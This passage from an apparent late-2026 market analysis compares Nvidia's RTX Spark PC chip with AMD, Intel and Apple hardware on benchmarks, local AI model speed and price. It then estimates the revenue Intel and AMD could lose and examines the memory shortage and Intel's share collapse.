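A third comparison favours AMD. The hardware-testing site StorageReview compared the Ryzen AI Halo, a small AMD desktop with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, with Nvidia's DGX Spark, whose chip is closely related to RTX Spark. StorageReview's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review* found that the AMD machine compressed files 11% faster, decompressed them 38% faster and finished compiling LLVM, a very large program, 14% sooner. Both machines ran native programs on Linux, so emulation did not affect the results.

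These results put RTX Spark's CPU roughly level with good AMD and Intel laptop chips when all cores are busy. It also matches Apple's M3 Max, which dates from 2023. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* says that Apple "wins the CPU war". When Apple left Intel, its own chips were enough faster to make up for the slowdown from translating x86 programs. RTX Spark's CPU has no such lead, so x86 programs that depend on the CPU will probably run more slowly on it than on a good Intel or AMD laptop.

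### How memory limits the speed of an AI model

Nvidia's best argument for the chip is its memory. A model with 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each fills 60 GB, so it fits in 128 GB but not in an ordinary laptop's 16 GB. Bandwidth then limits how fast the model can write. For one user, the upper limit is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

RTX Spark can read up to 300 GB from memory a second. A model that has to read all 60 GB for every token can write at most 300 ÷ 60 = 5 tokens a second, or perhaps four words. That is about as fast as a person reads, but an agent may write thousands of tokens before it produces a result, and 3,000 tokens would take ten minutes.

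Many recent models avoid this with a design called mixture of experts. It divides the model's parameters into groups, called experts, and a small part of the model selects a few of them for each token. If the model uses 5 billion parameters per token, the chip reads only 2.5 GB, and the limit rises to 300 ÷ 2.5 = 120 tokens a second. All 60 GB still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. This kind of model suits RTX Spark well, because it needs a lot of memory but the chip reads little of it for each token.

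OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B is such a model. It uses about 5 billion parameters per token, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* puts its memory requirement at about 60 GB. (Android Authority's 80 GB leaves more room for long conversations.)

### Measured speeds

The measured speeds are all below the limits, some far below. The figures for Qwen3.8 27B come from StorageReview's tests, as reported in Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). Qwen3.8 27B is a Chinese model that uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. The compressed version tested keeps some parameters at more than 4 bits, so it takes up roughly 16.5 GB. The GPT-OSS figures are from Signal65's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look*. GB10 is the chip in both the DGX Spark and a Dell desktop.

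| Machine | Model | Bandwidth | Upper limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X (RTX Spark) | Qwen3.8 27B | 300 GB/s | 18 tokens/s | 13.1 tokens/s |
| Dell desktop (GB10) | Qwen3.8 27B | 273 GB/s | 17 tokens/s | 11.0 tokens/s |
| Corsair V20C (Intel graphics card) | Qwen3.8 27B | 608 GB/s | 37 tokens/s | 19.8 tokens/s |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (GB10) | GPT-OSS 120B | 273 GB/s | 109 tokens/s | 38.5 tokens/s |
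| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | GPT-OSS 120B | 256 GB/s | 102 tokens/s | 43.3 tokens/s |

RTX Spark reached about 70% of its limit with the smaller model. GPT-OSS fell much further short of the limit on both machines. Parts of that model are stored at higher precision, and in Signal65's test the chip also had to read cached data for a conversation of about 32,000 tokens. Even so, the DGX Spark generated text with GPT-OSS nearly eight times as fast as RTX Spark could with a 120-billion-parameter model of the older type.

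The Corsair is a conventional PC that cost $3,999.99 and has an Intel Arc Pro B70, a graphics card that launched at $949. For one user, it was 51% faster than the ASUS. It reached only about half the speed its bandwidth allows, which may mean that Intel's software for AI models has room to improve. The comparison is inexact because the Corsair ran Linux and the ASUS ran Windows, and the prompts may have differed in length. The card also has far less than 128 GB of its own memory, so GPT-OSS 120B would not fit on it.

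RTX Spark did better when several people or agents used the model at once. With eight requests, the ASUS generated 40.0 tokens a second in total and a similar desktop from MSI generated 39.8, compared with 35.4 for the Corsair. The chip can read a parameter once and use it for all eight requests, so memory bandwidth matters less and Nvidia's faster arithmetic matters more. Each user gets only 5 tokens a second, so the higher total is more useful for agents working in the background than for people waiting for an answer.

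Reviewers were most enthusiastic about running AI models locally. Killian called the HP's local AI performance excellent, and Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* also praised the Surface's. Barr, who had not seen the point of running models locally before, found the Surface the best reason yet to try it.

Buyers have reason to check how a machine divides its memory. "Unified" memory is a single set of chips, but Windows and the PC maker's software determine how much of it an AI model can easily use. On the 64 GB Asus laptop that Jon Peddie Research tested, the recommended setting reserves 31.8 GB for graphics.

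### AMD's machines with large unified memory

The closest x86 equivalent is AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ series, whose first generation was code-named Strix Halo. It also combines a CPU and a large GPU with up to 128 GB of shared memory. HP's ZBook Ultra G1a laptop uses one of these chips, so buyers can get this much memory in a laptop without choosing Arm.

AMD's machines cost much less. Voltgrid News found the following prices for 128 GB desktops:

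| Desktop | Chip | Storage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 1 TB | $3,499.99 |
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 2 TB | $3,649.99 |
| Beelink GTR9 Pro 495 | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 495 series | 2 TB | $4,799 |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | Nvidia RTX Spark | 2 TB | $5,999.99 |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop | Nvidia RTX Spark | 2 TB | $7,590 |
| Dell Pro Precision | Nvidia GB10 | 2 TB | $7,901 |

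With the same storage, the cheapest RTX Spark desktop costs $2,350 (64%) more than the cheapest AMD one. Part of the difference is due to the brand, since GMKtec, which makes the AMD desktop, is a small company that few IT departments would buy from. The Beelink, which has a newer AMD chip, is still $1,200 cheaper than Microsoft's desktop.

For a single user, the extra money buys little speed in generating text. In Signal65's test, AMD's machine generated text 12% faster than the DGX Spark when running GPT-OSS 120B. RTX Spark has 10% more memory bandwidth than the DGX Spark, which would put it at about 42 tokens a second, close to AMD's 43. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* also found AMD's desktop and the DGX Spark roughly level in a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, while Tom's Hardware found the DGX Spark generally a little ahead of Strix Halo. These gaps are small enough that a different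 model or a newer driver could reverse them.

Both companies' machines run older language model designs slowly. HotHardware tried Llama 3.1 70B, which uses all 70 billion parameters for each token, and got six to seven tokens a second even after compressing the model to 3 bits per parameter.

Nvidia's chip is clearly faster at processing prompts, which a model must do before it starts to answer. An agent's prompt may include a long document or thousands of lines of code. A chip can process many prompt tokens at once, so its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. When Signal65 added 512 new tokens to a long conversation, GPT-OSS 120B took 0.41 seconds to begin its answer on the DGX Spark and 1.3 seconds on AMD's machine. At those rates, a new prompt of 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 words, would take 26 seconds on Nvidia's machine and 83 on AMD's. Both would probably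 do better than that, because chips usually handle long prompts more efficiently than short ones.

How much this matters depends on how the agent works. Good agent software keeps what the model has already read and processes only the new part at each step. In Signal65's test of a whole step of this kind, with 512 tokens in and 128 out, the DGX Spark took 3.7 seconds and AMD's machine took 4.3, a difference few users would notice. When StorageReview ran many requests at once, AMD's machine was two to four times slower in most tests, and up to 8.8 times slower with GPT-OSS 120B and very long prompts.

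The reviews that call the two platforms equal and those that put Nvidia far ahead are both right about what they measured. One person chatting with a model, or running one well-designed agent, can save over $2,000 by choosing AMD. A small team sharing one machine, or someone who keeps giving the model new documents, has a good reason to pay for Nvidia.

CUDA is the other reason to pay more. Tom's Hardware described its absence from Apple's Mac Studio as a deal-breaker for some buyers, and AMD's chips lack it too. This is a small problem for people who only want to run popular models, because the common programs for running them also support AMD. But researchers whose own code uses CUDA would have to rewrite it.

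The top AMD machines have more memory than RTX Spark machines. AMD's newer chips, code-named Gorgon Halo, were available with 192 GB by mid-October (Amir, 2026, *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field*). In September, AMD tested such a machine with 128 GB set aside for graphics. That is enough to hold a 120-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, which takes up 120 GB. The same model would leave an RTX Spark machine with almost no memory for Windows.

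Apple's machines have more memory bandwidth than either company's. Tom's Hardware gives 546 GB a second for a Mac Studio with the M4 Max, twice the DGX Spark's figure. With comparable memory and storage, the Mac cost about $700 more than the DGX Spark at the time. It may well be the better buy for text generation speed alone.

### Creative work

In June, NVIDIA (2026) promised that RTX Spark could render 3D scenes of more than 90 GB. This is an advantage over most x86 laptops because GPU rendering works best when the whole scene fits in the GPU's memory, and even the most expensive Nvidia laptop GPU has only 24 GB. Few artists make scenes that large, but those who do would otherwise need a workstation.

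Jon Peddie Research tested the Asus laptop with a beta version of Blender, a free 3D program, and praised the GPU. Walker reports that Nvidia has also brought part of its DLSS software to Blender, to clean up the rough picture artists see while working on a scene. Jon Peddie Research found Windows on Arm mature for general use but not yet for specialised applications, so architects and engineers should check each program before buying. An illustrator who uses only Adobe's software probably has little to worry about.

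Reviewers disagree about how the RTX Spark machines compare with Apple's. Tom's Guide wrote that Nvidia's GPU "just broke my testing charts", while Barr found the M5 Max MacBook Pro ahead in both CPU and GPU. Hardawar (2026) also put the Surface behind Apple in *Surface Laptop Ultra review*. Barr was judging what he called "raw number crunching". Programs that use DLSS or Nvidia's 4-bit arithmetic benefit far more from an Nvidia GPU, so a reviewer who tests several of them will get results more favourable to Nvidia. Apple also sells several chips under the M5 name, and the Max is the most expensive in a MacBook Pro.

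The RTX Spark is faster in a desktop than in a laptop, but the gain is small relative to the extra power. Hunt and Bowden (2026), in *I tested NVIDIA's RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, found that AI image generation was nearly 22% faster on the ASUS desktop. Nvidia allows the chip 140 watts in a desktop and at most 80 in a laptop, so the desktop's maximum is 75% higher. Thin laptops therefore lose little speed to their lower power limit. Bithrey (2026), in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, confirms that the desktop's graphics are faster than any laptop version's but mentions that the desktop is expensive.

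### Games

Gaming was the weakest part of Nvidia's case. Tom's Hardware concluded from the top version of the Surface that gaming "isn't its strong suit". Chiappetta called the GPU class-leading, but presumably meant among chips that combine a CPU and a GPU. RTX Spark's GPU is bigger than those in Intel's and AMD's combined chips. Gaming laptops have a separate GPU with its own fast memory, and the larger of these GPUs can draw 150 watts, nearly twice RTX Spark's total power budget.

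Barr found that heavy programs, especially games, took longer to load under emulation than on x86 machines, even after the first launch. Windows saves its translations of these programs to disk, but this evidently doesn't help enough. Some online games won't start at all because of their anti-cheat drivers.

Some RTX Spark laptops are no more portable than x86 gaming laptops with Nvidia GPUs. The Surface weighs 4.5 pounds (2 kg) and is 18 millimetres thick. Barr found it slightly heavier than one such gaming laptop, the Lenovo Legion 5i, while another, the Razer Blade 16, is thinner than the Surface and only marginally heavier. HP's OmniBook is closer to what Nvidia promised, since Killian praised its light case and quiet fans.

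### Battery life and speed off the charger

Nvidia's June announcement promised all-day battery life. The reviews are mixed, even for the same laptop.

| Reviewer | Laptop | Verdict on battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Barr | Surface Laptop Ultra | Enough for a work day |
| Hellard | Surface Laptop Ultra | Mediocre |
| Killian | HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | Mediocre |
| Chiappetta | RTX Spark in general | Decent |

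How the reviewers used the laptops probably explains most of this. Few laptops have batteries larger than 100 watt-hours because airlines generally set that limit for cabin luggage. At 80 watts, a battery of that size would last an hour and a quarter. To last eight hours, the whole laptop, including the screen, can average no more than 12.5 watts, which is possible for someone who writes and browses but not for someone who runs an AI agent for half the morning. The reviewers also had different expectations. Barr compared the Surface with gaming laptops, which often need a charger by lunchtime, while Hellard was thinking partly of office workers, who can get much longer battery life for less money.

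The laptops are more impressive under heavy load on battery power. Barr lists strong performance off the charger among the Surface's main advantages. A gaming laptop may draw more than 200 watts when plugged in, which is more than its battery can supply, so it slows down a lot when unplugged. RTX Spark never draws more power than a battery can supply. This may matter more to a video editor on a train than any score measured at a desk, although Apple's laptops have offered the same advantage for years.

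### Who should buy which

An RTX Spark machine is the better choice for buyers who need both Nvidia's software and a lot of memory, and for some who need a powerful portable GPU. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* called the desktop brilliant but described the "AI tax" as optional for most people. Intel and AMD machines remain the better choice for the larger groups of buyers, including nearly everyone spending less than $2,500.

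| Buyer | Better choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer whose code uses CUDA and whose models need over 64 GB | RTX Spark | No x86 laptop offers both in one chip |
| Small team sharing one AI desktop | RTX Spark | Much faster than AMD with many requests or long prompts |
| 3D artist with scenes too big for an ordinary GPU | RTX Spark, if every program works on Arm | Up to 128 GB of shared memory |
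| Video editor who often works unplugged | RTX Spark | Keeps its speed on battery |
| One person running large models at home | AMD with 128 GB | Similar writing speed for $2,350 less |
| Anyone whose models need more than 128 GB | AMD with 192 GB | RTX Spark stops at 128 GB |
| One person running a 27-billion-parameter model | PC with an Intel Arc Pro B70 | 51% faster and cheaper |
| Game player | x86 laptop with a separate Nvidia GPU | Faster graphics, and all Windows games work |
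| Office worker or student | Ordinary x86 laptop | Web and office programs gain nothing from the big GPU |
| Company with old programs or unusual equipment | x86 | No emulation or missing drivers |

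## How much of Intel's and AMD's revenue is at risk

Intel and AMD together take in about $44 billion a year from PC processors. RTX Spark could cost them less than 1% of that or about 10%, depending on how many machines Nvidia's partners sell. The machines had been on sale for only seven weeks by early December 2026, so sales figures can't yet show how large the loss will be. But one can calculate the loss at different sales levels and judge which levels are plausible.

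### What the two companies make from PCs

Intel's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Its Client Computing and Physical AI Group brought in $8.1 billion of that. The group sells mostly PC processors, along with some chips for robots and industrial machines.

AMD reports PC processors and gaming products, such as console chips and graphics cards, as one segment. The segment's third-quarter revenue was $3.72 billion, of which gaming made up $773 million, leaving $2.95 billion for PC processors (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*).

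| July to September 2026 | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $16.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Client revenue | $8.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Change in client revenue from a year earlier | −5% | +7% |
| Client share of total revenue | 49% | 22% |
| Data-centre revenue | $7.3 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Change in data-centre revenue from a year earlier | +78% | +97% |

At this quarter's rate, the two companies would take in $44 billion of client revenue a year. That is close to their total for 2025, when AMD (2026) reported $10.6 billion and Intel's client group took in about $32 billion.

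Intel is much more exposed than AMD. *Intel Earnings* (Colello, 2026) puts PCs at 50–60% of Intel's revenue in a normal quarter. The share was slightly lower in the reported quarter only because server sales grew so fast.

### What each RTX Spark machine would cost them

Suppose that every RTX Spark PC replaces a PC with a $300 x86 processor. That price is a compromise between the average chip and the best ones. Dividing the $11 billion of client revenue by the 60.8 million x86 PC processors that Jon Peddie Research counted in the same quarter gives about $180 per processor. The actual average must be a little lower, because client revenue includes some other parts. But RTX Spark competes with expensive processors, and Intel has listed its fastest laptop chips at over $600, although large PC makers pay less than the list price.

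| RTX Spark PCs a year | Share of x86 PC processors | Revenue lost | Share of client revenue | Share of Intel's total revenue | Share of AMD's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.4% | $0.3 billion | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 million | 2% | $1.5 billion | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 15 million | 6% | $4.5 billion | 10% | 5% | 2.2% |

The last two columns divide the loss between the companies in proportion to their client revenue. AMD's share of the loss could be larger than shown, because its Ryzen AI Max+ chips are the closest x86 equivalent to RTX Spark.

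If Nvidia takes only premium sales from Intel and AMD, the average lost sale might be worth $500. Losing one million sales a year would then reduce their combined client revenue by $0.5 billion, or 1.1%, and losing five million would reduce it by $2.5 billion, or 5.7%.

At $500 per processor, losing 15 million sales would cost Intel and AMD $7.5 billion, or 17%, but there are probably too few premium buyers for Nvidia to take that many sales. If premium models are about an eighth of the market, people buy roughly 30 million of them a year, and Nvidia would need half of those sales. To sell 15 million machines, it would have to reach ordinary laptops, whose processors are cheaper. Losing five million processors at $500 and ten million at $180 would cost Intel and AMD $4.3 billion, close to the table's figure. The $300 assumption is therefore reasonable for the largest scenario but probably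 too low for the other two.

Some RTX Spark sales will not take revenue from Intel or AMD, because the buyers might otherwise have bought a MacBook Pro, a Snapdragon laptop or Nvidia's own DGX Spark. If that is true of four buyers in ten, sales of five million machines would cost Intel and AMD $0.9 billion instead of $1.5 billion, at $300 per processor.

Intel and AMD could lose more revenue from price cuts than from lost sales. If Dell or HP can credibly threaten to use Nvidia's chip in more models, Intel and AMD may have to charge less for processors they would have sold anyway. A 5% price cut on all client processors would cost them $2.2 billion a year. A 10% cut limited to expensive chips would cost $1.1 billion if those chips bring in a quarter of client revenue.

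Intel also loses more profit than AMD on each lost sale, because it has to pay for its factories whether or not they are busy. At the midpoint of Intel's forecast for October to December, revenue falls by $1 billion from the previous quarter, and gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, falls from 43% to 37.1%. Together, these reduce gross profit by about $1.35 billion. An explosion at an Intel factory in Israel accounts for roughly $0.4 billion of this, and changes in what Intel sells probably account for some of the rest. Even so, a lost PC processor sale seems to cost Intel most of the processor's price, at least in the short term.

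AMD pays TSMC to make its chips and can order fewer if sales fall. At a gross margin of 54%, it would lose about $160 of gross profit for each $300 processor it failed to sell. In the five-million scenario, Intel could lose close to $1 billion of pre-tax profit a year and AMD about $0.2 billion. If PCs were the only cause, the share price falls on 1 June implied larger losses, nearer to those in the 15-million scenario.

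### Which scenario is plausible

Five million machines a year is roughly the rate at which all PC makers together were selling Copilot+ PCs in early 2025, though it is a small share of a market of well over 200 million. Copilot+ PCs started at $999, while RTX Spark machines start at about $2,600, so buyers would have to spend at least $13 billion a year to reach that volume.

The 15-million scenario would require Nvidia to sell more Arm PC chips than all companies except Apple combined were selling in early 2026. Those companies were shipping about 14 million a year, including those in cheap Chromebooks. At today's starting price, buyers would spend $39 billion on 15 million RTX Spark machines.

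Analysts who expect a niche product are in effect predicting roughly the smallest scenario. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research thinks traditional Windows machines will remain the majority for several years, and Futurum Research's forecast of slow AI PC purchases until about 2028 also suggests a slow start. But O'Donnell's prediction would still be correct if Nvidia sold 15 million machines a year, because other Windows PCs would easily outnumber them.

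TrendForce and Counterpoint Research are more optimistic about Arm. Their forecasts for 2029 and 2030 would allow Arm-based Windows machines to reach about 17% of laptops sold, or about 30 million a year if people buy 180 million laptops annually by then. Nvidia would need half of those sales to reach 15 million, with Qualcomm and any newcomers sharing the rest. Neither firm forecast Nvidia's sales specifically, and earlier forecasts for Arm PCs were far too high.

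One to two million machines seems a reasonable guess for 2027. Reaching five million would probably require cheaper models, and Nvidia's next PC chip is not due until 2028.

Research firms usually publish their October-to-December counts in January and February. Nvidia sales at a rate of one million processors a year would add about 0.4 percentage points to Arm's share of PC processors, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in Mac or Chromebook sales. A rate of five million would add nearly two points, enough to notice easily.

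### How the memory shortage shrank the PC market

The memory shortage had already hurt PC sales more than RTX Spark is likely to for years. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in PCs and servers. AI chips in data centres use a stacked form called high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. As the memory makers moved production to the kinds of memory AI companies wanted, they had less left for PCs. They can't fix this quickly, because a new factory takes years to build.

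PC makers have to raise prices, install less memory or accept lower profits. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said PC prices had risen significantly and were straining companies' IT budgets (Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*).

PC sales fell suddenly. Counterpoint Research estimated a decline of 4% from a year earlier for April to June (Wheatley, 2026, *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance*). For July to September, research firms estimated a decline of 21% to 22.4% (EconoTimes, 2026, *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown*). Memory was probably not the only reason. The approaching end of Windows 10 support had lifted sales in the same months of 2025, which makes 2026 look worse by comparison.

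RTX Spark can't have caused this decline, because Intel's quarter ended on 26 September and the first RTX Spark laptops went on sale on 16 October. Some buyers may have postponed a purchase after Nvidia's announcement in June, and PC makers may have ordered fewer expensive x86 chips to make room for the new models. Both effects must have been small, since few people buy laptops at these prices and AMD's client revenue rose.

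Intel and AMD's combined client revenue at first fell only about 2%, while PC shipments fell by more than a fifth. The two companies probably sold more expensive processors on average, but PC makers also seem to have bought more chips than they needed. Jon Peddie Research's figures imply that shipments of x86 PC processors rose by about 6% between the first quarter and the third, while shipments of finished PCs fell.

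PC makers then began using up their stocks. Tan said they had been doing so "aggressively", and faster over the previous two months. Intel expects client sales to drop 20%, from $8.1 billion in the third quarter to about $6.5 billion in the fourth. At $300 per processor, RTX Spark would have to replace more than five million Intel-based PCs in a single quarter to cause that $1.6 billion drop.

The dates and the size of the fall support Intel's explanation that memory prices caused it, although Intel has an obvious reason to blame them instead of a competitor. Its next results will show a steep decline in PC revenue during RTX Spark's first quarter on sale, and some news stories will probably link the decline to RTX Spark.

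Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, expects the weakness to continue "at least through the first half of next year" (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). Colello reports that Intel expects PC unit sales to fall 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027. PC makers shipped about 280 million machines in 2025, so if the whole market shrinks that much, they will ship nearly 60 million fewer in 2027 than in 2025. That drop is about four times the number of x86 PCs that Nvidia would displace in the largest scenario.

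If the PC market shrinks, the same number of lost sales will be a larger share of Intel's and AMD's revenue. If Intel's client revenue stays at $6.5 billion a quarter and AMD's falls by 10%, their combined client revenue will be under $37 billion a year. Five million RTX Spark machines would then cost them about 4% of that revenue instead of 3.4%.

Expensive memory affects Nvidia's partners too. If the price of memory rises by $5 per gigabyte, a laptop with 16 GB costs $80 more to build and one with 128 GB costs $640 more. People who can spend nearly $6,000 on a laptop may accept the increase, but the added cost makes it harder to put large amounts of unified memory in cheaper machines, which Nvidia would need to do to sell many millions of processors.

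### Why Intel's shares fell nearly 30% in a day

Intel published its results after the market closed on 29 October. News reports that evening gave falls of between 16% and 22%, depending on when reporters checked the price. The shares closed the next day at about $65, down nearly 30% from $92.07, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) put the loss in market value during the day at $140 billion, about five times what Intel lost when Nvidia announced RTX Spark.

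Intel's revenue for July to September was a little above the middle of the range that Intel (2026) had forecast in July, and adjusted earnings of 52 cents a share easily beat analysts' estimates. Investors were reacting to the forecast for the following quarter, which was revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion and adjusted earnings of 25 cents a share.

Reports disagree about how far this fell short of the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts.

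| Report | Consensus for fourth-quarter revenue | Shortfall at Intel's midpoint of $15.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Colello | $17.3 billion | 10% |
| MarketWatch | $17.1 billion | 9% |
| Wheatley | $17.1 billion | 9% |
| EconoTimes | $17.02 billion | 9% |
| Martin | $15.61 billion | 0.7% |

The EconoTimes figure comes from *Intel Forecasts Fourth-Quarter EPS Below Consensus After Q3 Beat* (2026). The first four figures differ slightly, as is normal, because data companies include different analysts and update their averages at different times. Martin's figure is almost certainly wrong. A 0.7% shortfall would hardly explain the worst day in half a century, and Martin's earnings consensus of 44 cents nearly matches the 43 cents in other reports. Intel therefore forecast about 9–10% less revenue and over 40% less profit per share than analysts had expected.

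PCs account for most of the revenue shortfall. The explosion in Israel, which killed two workers, will reduce fourth-quarter revenue by about $300 million, according to Colello. That lost revenue is from server chips and makes up between a sixth and a fifth of the shortfall. Wheatley reports a cost of $600 million over two quarters.

Investors were also already selling Intel before the results. The shares lost about 45% in October (Ehsan, 2026, *Intel Is Down 45% in October, Its Worst Month Ever*), and prices in Dow Jones' *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026) imply that they began the month at about $120. Roughly half of the month's dollar loss therefore came before the forecast. Wheatley attributes the earlier decline to worries about how much technology companies were spending on AI data centres.

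Colello lowered his estimate of Intel's value from $105 to $85 a share because he expected less PC revenue in the near term. He thought the sell-off was largely justified, and did not mention Nvidia among the causes.

Other companies' share prices also suggest that investors were worried about falling PC sales, not just customers switching between chip suppliers. Before the market opened on 30 October, Dell was down 13%, AMD 10% and Nvidia 3% (Moadel (2026), in *Intel Plunges 25% as Weak Outlook and PC Slump Overshadow Earnings Beat*). Dell's fall is the most informative because it sells PCs with Intel's, AMD's and Nvidia's processors, so it has much more to fear from customers no longer buying PCs than from them switching processors.

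### How server sales cushion both companies

AMD's shares fell 10.9% on 30 October and another 7.5% on the next trading day, to $466.84, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). AMD published its own results on 3 November. The shares rose that evening and had reached $594 by 12 November, 27% above their price on the day before the results.

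The difference came from data centres, which investors cared about more than PCs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time* reports that AMD's client and gaming business also faced double-digit declines going into 2027, though its chief executive, Lisa Su, expected AMD's PC business to do better than the market (MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026)). AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for October to December, give or take 3%. Even the bottom of that range, $16.5 billion, is above the top of Intel's.

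At the midpoint of the forecast, AMD's revenue would grow by $3.6 billion in three months, which is more than its entire client revenue. PC processors have become a sideline for AMD, and they are less profitable than its data centre business. The client and gaming segment had an operating margin of 15% in the third quarter, compared with 34% for data centres. AMD could lose a few hundred million dollars of PC sales a year to Nvidia with little effect on its overall results.

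Servers help Intel too. Its data-centre revenue rose about $3.2 billion from a year earlier, while its client revenue fell only about $0.4 billion. But Intel can't make enough server chips to benefit fully from the demand. Tan listed three obstacles: the yield and speed of the Intel 3 manufacturing process, an industry-wide shortage of a packaging material, and the shutdown in Israel. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* that Intel has to expand server production while dealing with too much capacity and inventory for PCs. Intel's total revenue will therefore probably fall in the fourth quarter despite strong server demand, while AMD's rises.

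Both companies depend on AI companies continuing to build data centres for the server sales that can offset lost PC revenue. If AI companies cut back, memory should eventually become cheaper and PC sales should recover, but Intel and AMD would lose server sales first. Nvidia's Vera processors also compete directly with Intel's and AMD's server chips. Because server revenue is growing by billions of dollars a quarter, a successful Vera could cost AMD in particular far more than RTX Spark could.

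## How Intel and AMD have responded

Intel and AMD have mostly responded to RTX Spark with chips they were already developing. A new processor takes several years to design, so neither company could have designed one between June and December 2026. AMD already sold a close equivalent and has since raised its maximum memory. Intel has no equivalent, but a chip it is developing with Nvidia is the most likely to become one.

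### What executives said and what happened next

Alex Katouzian, who runs Intel's PC business, called Nvidia's entry "a good thing" on 2 June, according to Channels TV's *Competition From Nvidia PC Chip A ‘Good Thing’, Says Intel* (2026). He expected Intel to do well because it had "every segment covered" and its customers trusted it. Intel sells processors for nearly every kind of PC. The main exception is the kind RTX Spark was made for, a thin laptop whose main chip combines a big GPU with a lot of shared memory. Intel was also short of chips at the time, so PC makers could not always buy the processors it offered.

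Nish Neelalojanan, a senior product manager in the same business, was more guarded. Neelalojanan praised Nvidia's products in Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns it has 'a healthy dose of paranoia'* (2026), but predicted "tons of compatibility" problems, including with copy protection, and raised the likely price as another concern. The autumn reviews partly supported both criticisms, although most common office software had native versions by then.

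Neelalojanan also said Intel had the right mix of CPU and GPU for games and for running AI models. This claim is harder to defend for large models. The Intel-based desktop that beat an RTX Spark machine in StorageReview's test relied on a separate graphics card, which wouldn't fit in a thin laptop.

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Nvidia "a good friend" and said Intel was delighted to have it as an investor (The Edge Singapore). Nvidia had sold a quarter of its Intel shares within four months.

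AMD's executives were more combative. Rahul Tikoo, the head of its PC business, welcomed Nvidia to a market in which AMD had been "the only game in town for almost two years" (Tom's Hardware's *AMD executives react to Nvidia’s RTX Spark* (2026)). He was exaggerating, since the first machines with AMD's Strix Halo chips had gone on sale in early 2025, less than a year and a half earlier, and Apple had sold laptops with 128 GB of unified memory since 2023.

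Tikoo promised that the next version, Gorgon Halo, would arrive between July and September and be "a better product" than Nvidia's. AMD first showed an HP laptop with the chip in July. At the IFA trade show in September, AMD's Jack Huynh ran Microsoft Flight Simulator on it, but Gizmodo's *AMD Has Its Own RTX Spark PCs* (2026) criticized AMD for giving almost no further details and having few other models to show. Machines with 192 GB were available by mid-October, so AMD was at most a couple of weeks late.

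Whether Gorgon Halo is better than RTX Spark depends on the buyer. It can have 50% more memory, but Tom's Hardware describes it as largely a refresh, with the same CPU and GPU designs as its predecessor. It therefore probably still processes long prompts slowly, which was the older chip's main weakness.

AMD's software chief, Andrej Zdravkovic, told developers "you're just wrong if you don't get a Strix Halo notebook". Zdravkovic argued that CUDA mattered less than it had three years earlier because developers could easily move to ROCm, AMD's software for programming GPUs, unless their programs used commands only Nvidia had. Many of the researchers with the best reason to buy RTX Spark use such programs.

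By November, memory prices had become the bigger worry. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company was planning for a double-digit percentage fall in PC shipments in 2027 but expected to do better than the market, partly by selling more to companies (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD had beaten the market in the third quarter, though PC makers had inflated its sales by stockpiling processors.

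### Nvidia's stake in Intel

Nvidia is Intel's competitor, business partner and shareholder. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel shares, and Intel agreed to build x86 PC processors that include Nvidia graphics and x86 server processors for Nvidia's own AI systems (CIO Dive).

Nvidia's Intel shares turned out to be an excellent investment. Fortune's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026) reports that Nvidia held about 214.8 million of them on 30 June, the same number it had agreed to buy. It almost certainly held all of them on 1 June, when they were worth $23.5 billion at the closing price. The fall of $5.35 a share had given Nvidia a paper loss of about $1.15 billion.

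| Date | Intel shares held by Nvidia | Share price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, agreed purchase | 214.8 million | $23.28 | $5.0 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | 214.8 million | about $44 | $9.5 billion |
| 29 May | 214.8 million | $114.68 | $24.6 billion |
| 1 June | 214.8 million | $109.33 | $23.5 billion |
| 30 June | 214.8 million | about $140 | $30 billion |
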